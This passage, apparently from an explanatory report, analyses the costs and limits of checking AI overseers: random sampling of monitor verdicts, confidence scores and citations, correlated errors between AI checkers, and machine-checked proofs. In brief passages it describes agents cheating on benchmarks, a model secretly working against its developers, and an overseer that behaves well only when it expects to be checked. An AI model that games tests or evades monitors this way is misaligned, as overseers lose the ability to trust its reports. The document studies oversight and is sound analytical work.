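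In their account, developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. In most of science, later experiments expose mistaken judgements, but here the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

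Combining evidence from several papers creates a further problem, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is secretly working against its developers, and each of ten reassuring papers would halve those odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and count as only one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Researchers who mistakenly treated the papers as independent would be far too confident in the model, even if each paper were sound on its own.

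Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents can also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and agents can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully.

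Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but don't measure an error rate, and some of the evidence from the Anthropic studies counts against their argument. Wen and colleagues could understand their agents' methods and spent far less time verifying them than they would have spent inventing them. But they did not foresee how the agents would cheat, which fits the prediction about unfamiliar mistakes.

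Chen and colleagues consider their own project comparatively safe because they use a benchmark, not a fallible person, to judge whether a fix works. This reasoning is convincing for individual attempts but less so for the project as a whole, because people decided that the benchmarks measured deception or flattery. If they were wrong, the agents would have spent 48 hours optimizing for the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues expect this risk to grow once agents also design the measures, since one flawed measure would distort all the research that relied on it.

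### The cost of designing the score

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main limit on this kind of research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. As part of that design work in the August study, the researchers read about 25 of a benchmark's questions and 25 model responses before accepting it. They checked that the answers were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that it revealed the intended fault rather than just a confused model.

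The study needed about 50 benchmarks, with three to five visible ones and a hidden one for each fault. Reading 2,500 questions or responses at two minutes each would take about 83 hours and cost $12,500 at $150 an hour. Even this light inspection could cost more than running all the agents for the full 48 hours, which would come to at most $9,600 at $4 an hour. The inspection estimate leaves out the benchmarks that the researchers rejected and the much larger job of creating benchmarks.

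Other researchers had already published most of those benchmarks. If the online shop's agent hid mistakes in a way that no public test covers, the shop would have to build its own benchmark and keep some of the scenarios back for a final test. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need to be selected again as models improve, so the shop might also have to repeat part of this work for each new model.

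Some faults can't be benchmarked yet. Chen and colleagues point out that a fault may be too new or too rare for anyone to have measured it, so the agents have no score to improve. People, or AI systems whose work people can check, would first have to notice the fault and describe it well enough to test for it.

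## When checking an automated overseer can be made cheap

Chen and colleagues accepted each benchmark after reading about 25 of its questions. Anyone who relies on an automated overseer also has to decide how much of its work to check. Checking everything can cost more than automation saves, but without any checks a developer doesn't know how often the overseer is wrong. To spend less on checking, the developer can check a random sample, have the overseer state its confidence and sources, add a second AI checker, or ask for a proof that a program can check.

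### When a check is worth buying

Suppose the online shop's monitor clears a transcript. The clearance has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong clearance costs the shop L. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check costs v and reveals an error with probability d, so a shop that buys it pays v and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average. The check is worth buying when

v + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

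which simplifies to

v < p × d × L

L should include only the loss that the check can still prevent. Detecting the agent's attempt to send the customer list to a stranger is worth much less after the list has gone. v should include the time people spend on the check's false alarms.

Suppose checking one transcript costs $1 and reveals 80% of errors. If one clearance in 1,000 is wrong and each error costs $5,000, the check is worth $4 on average, more than it costs. If only one clearance in 10,000 is wrong, the check is worth 40 cents, less than it costs. But at that lower error rate, the check is worth $800 if each error costs $10 million.

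In that last case, the check finds one error in every 12,500 transcripts. A reviewer who checked 20 transcripts a day, 250 days a year, would find one every two and a half years. The shop would have spent $12,500 to prevent a $10 million loss, but on almost any day the checks would look like a waste of money.

But a useless check also finds nothing, and reviewers who rarely find anything may stop looking closely. If d fell from 80% to 8%, the check would be worth a tenth as much, but the daily record would look almost the same. The shop can measure d by planting transcripts with known problems. It still has to decide whose losses to count, and as Catalini and colleagues argue, a firm that bears only part of L will run too few checks.

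The rule also requires a value for p, which nobody knows when an overseer is new.

### What a random sample can establish

If an overseer is wrong in a share r of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen results are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. So if n random checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The table is based on an assumed cost of $25 per check, or ten minutes at $150 an hour.

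| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $750,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $75 million |

If reviewers find one error in 300 checks, they can rule out only error rates above about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, they would need about 475 checks in total with no second error.

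The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many results the overseer produces, so sampling is attractive at high volume. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a $7,500 sample adds less than a tenth of a cent per exchange, even if one day's exchanges bear the whole cost. But an error rate of 1% on that service would still mean 100,000 wrong verdicts a day.

A developer can stop checking individual results once the share with an error that a check would reveal is below v/L, where v is the price of a check and L is the loss from one error. Ruling out a higher share takes 3L/v checks, which cost 3L in total. Without other evidence, showing that further checking is unnecessary therefore costs about three times the loss from one error, or $15,000 for errors that cost $5,000 and $30 million for errors that cost $10 million. Cheaper checks don't reduce this total, because they are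 worth buying at lower error rates, and ruling out a lower rate takes more checks.

Sampling is therefore a good way to justify light checking of ordinary mistakes and a poor way to justify it for disasters.

The calculation assumes that reviewers choose at random from all the results the developer wants to rely on and recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks rule out an error rate above 1.25% instead of 1%. It also assumes that the overseer and the material it reads stay the same. After an update to the monitor or the agent it watches, the old sample is weak evidence of the current error rate.

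Random sampling works less well when an overseer's mistakes are concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose the shop's monitor is right about everything except transcripts in which the agent opens payment records, which make up one in 10,000. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a transcript. The 1% bound on the error rate is correct, but it is a poor guide to the expected loss, because every error occurs where errors do the most damage.

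An overseer working against its developer could also behave well whenever it expected a check. The developer can prevent this by choosing which verdicts to check after the overseer has recorded them. Reviewers would still count errors as correct if they were designed to look right.

The shop can sample risky transcripts more heavily, for example by checking 300 that involve payment records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates why a plain random sample may not be enough to test an AI grader. If 20 of 1,000 items contain defects, a typical sample of 100 includes two of them, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defective and 40 sound items gives a steadier estimate, although the tester has to reweight the results to reflect real traffic. In live traffic, nobody knows beforehand which items are defective, so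 the shop can only oversample on visible features, such as access to payment records.

Checking a sample of an overseer's findings can measure its false alarms but not the problems it missed. When Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in open-source software, the model produced 6,202 findings that it rated as serious. People, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove both real and serious, which is reasonable if the remaining findings resemble the assessed ones.

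### Asking for confidence and sources

People can check fewer results if the overseer shows them which ones are doubtful. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much work this saves on six document tasks typical of financial firms, such as extracting a fund's fees, screening names against a list and finding out whether an account balances. Ahuja ran each task on four language models in three set-ups and repeated each of the 72 combinations three times, which produced 5,093 answers to score.

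In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, which Ahuja calls "governed", it also had to cite the passage behind each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. In the third, the model also then checked its answers against the source and corrected them.

Ahuja then calculated how many answers a person would have to review, starting with the least confident, to leave errors in no more than 1% of them. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off for review using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing a cut-off with the errors already known makes it look as if a person would have to review far fewer answers than they would in use.

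| Set-up | Accuracy before review | Share a person must review | Combinations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Sources, confidence and self-verification | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% for the plain set-up follows from the design, because a reviewer with no confidence scores has no reason to read one answer before another. A real firm could do better by sampling each task separately. Every model extracted fund terms without error, so a sample of those answers would soon have justified reviewing few of them. Checking whether accounts balanced was much harder, with only 80% accuracy.

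Ahuja considers self-verification a poor trade-off because it took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and was "the only configuration that breaks the error bar". The counts in the table don't support such a sharp distinction. Self-verification exceeded the limit in four of 20 combinations and the set-up without it in three, a difference that could easily be chance.

Self-verification adds about ten seconds of computing per answer but saves about $130 per 100 answers if each review costs $25, so the extra time isn't a strong objection either. A more serious problem is that both set-ups exceeded the limit in 15% to 20% of combinations, even though Ahuja had calibrated them. A developer that relied on them to skip half of its checks would sometimes let through more errors than it planned.

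The models' confidence was only slightly informative. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a model was more confident in the right one an average of about 63% of the time without self-verification and 65% with it, where guessing would give 50%. For summaries of real financial filings, the figure was 52%. Reading an agent's transcript is probably more like summarising a long document than copying out a fund's fees, so developers should not expect confidence scores to halve the cost of checking a monitor.

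Citations are easier to use. A program can search the document for each quoted passage, and in the second set-up it would have found about 93% of them. When a monitor flags a transcript and quotes the command that triggered the flag, the reviewer can go straight to that command. A clearance is harder to support because the monitor would have to show that nothing in the transcript is wrong. It can't quote a problem it missed, though it can list the parts it read, which would expose a gap in coverage.

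Ahuja's study is small, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones. The models' mistakes were not deliberate, and the models had no incentive to misreport their confidence. Known answers can also be wrong, as one entry in the study's answer key was. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating an implausible result.

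### Adding a second AI checker

A second model can check the first for a few cents. If each misses 10% of problems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they still miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two checkers that each miss 10% would jointly miss 5.5%.

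Measuring shared mistakes takes some care, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

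If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the study compared each model only with those from other developers. If the trend continues, AI checkers will miss fewer problems as they improve, but a second checker will catch a smaller share of what the first one misses.

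They also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An overseer with this bias would be most lenient towards agents that tend to make the same mistakes it does.

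Later studies also found that language models share many mistakes, including models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of these questions, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models again had more correlated errors.

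In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it.

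None of these studies tested models on finding sabotage or reading agents' transcripts. The correlation of 0.77 describes errors in numerical forecasts, so it may not apply to missed problems. If it did, two checkers that each miss 10% of problems would both miss about 8% of them.

The code-review test by Yang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how correlated errors are in an actual oversight task, though between a person and an AI system rather than two AI systems. Human reviewers missed 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%, and 17.9% were missed by both. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 14% of the bugs. The implied correlation is only about 0.17, within the range for human forecasters. At that level, two checkers that each miss 10% would jointly miss 2.5%. This favors keeping some human reviewers alongside AI ones, even if the humans are less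 accurate.

A second AI checker can be worth buying even when it shares most of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the second would still catch about a fifth of the problems the first missed. If the first checker wrongly clears one transcript in 1,000 and each error costs $5,000, the second is worth about $1 per transcript, far more than an assumed running cost of 5 cents. But the developer may wrongly assume that the checkers' errors are independent and stop paying people to check transcripts.

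A majority vote among checkers discards a warning that only one of them gives, so an overseer looking for rare dangers should escalate a case when any checker flags it. Under that rule, each extra checker adds false alarms for people to review. A developer therefore gains more from a few checkers that work differently, such as a probe and a model that reads the text, than from many similar ones.

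Agreement between checkers does not show that either is accurate. Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

### Proofs that a program can check

A human or AI writes a machine-checked proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The final check therefore doesn't depend on a language model. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

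Checking that the proof is valid therefore takes almost no human time, however long the proof is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them to know that it is valid. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

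The technique can show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Until recently it was too expensive for most uses. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel in the sense of the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, that work would cost $6 million.

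Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length, which would take a person 50,000 hours to read at one line a second.

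The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of varied inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned what 239 of the project's test programs were supposed to do into formal properties. Claude then had to prove that each compiled program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. In some cases it first had to fix bugs in the code.

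The comparison with seL4 shows how far the cost of writing proofs has fallen, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification says. The new proofs do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs, as EconoTimes notes, and a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer or send data to the wrong person.

The proofs also concern a simplified model of a computer, with a RISC-V processor, fixed memory and a single thread. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof is about the machine code itself, so a fault in the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, would not undermine it.

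Somebody also has to check that a model matches the system it represents. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy parts of the program that runs most Python code into Lean, so that it could prove theorems about them. They tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second AI agent had to approve the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work had led to 418 bug reports about Python.

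The proofs are certain, but the evidence that the copy matches the original comes from a sample of inputs and an AI reviewer. If a copy matches the original on 30,000 random inputs, it probably differs on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs of that kind. But Andrews and Zhang say bugs occur in odd cases, which random inputs may never reach. The reviewer may also share the first agent's misunderstanding of the code. category.xyz solved this problem for one part of a blockchain system by proving the actual C++ function equivalent to the formal model.

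Even with a perfect model, people must judge whether the property is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes getting the specifications, models and assumptions right. Their employer sells help with this work, but the argument is sound. A kernel can establish that a property holds, but not that the property is what its author wanted.

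Having AI write the property as well would recreate the original problem. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ordinary software testing, where if the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and users have to check whether the tests express what they meant. The same is true of a formal property, but a property is often much shorter than the proof and the code, so people have less to read.

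The cost of this judgement falls when many proofs share one property. Suppose an expert needs two eight-hour days, at a cost of $2,400, to decide whether a property is adequate. Judging a separate property for each of 239 programs would cost about $574,000, while judging one property that covers them all would cost $2,400, or about $10 per program. Anthropic and Theorem could use much the same property throughout because the fuzz tests already defined success in a similar way. Theorem's *lf-lean* goes further for translations of programs from Rocq to Lean. A tool uses the original program to generate the property for each translation, so people can judge the tool instead of every property it produces.

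The online shop could prove that its access-control software never lets the agent read payment records. If the proof covers the right property and its model of the system is accurate, nobody has to look for that problem in the transcripts. The shop would still have to install the software as the proof assumes. In Anthropic's hacking tests, a configuration error gave Claude access to the open internet, and a proof about the isolation software would not have covered that mistake.

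Much of what overseers look for has no formal definition that a program could check. Nobody can yet write one for whether the agent is honest with its manager, or for whether a developer's evidence justifies concluding that a model's risk is low, which METR's reviewers had to judge. For those questions, the shop and the developer still depend on samples, imperfect checkers and people who read the transcripts.
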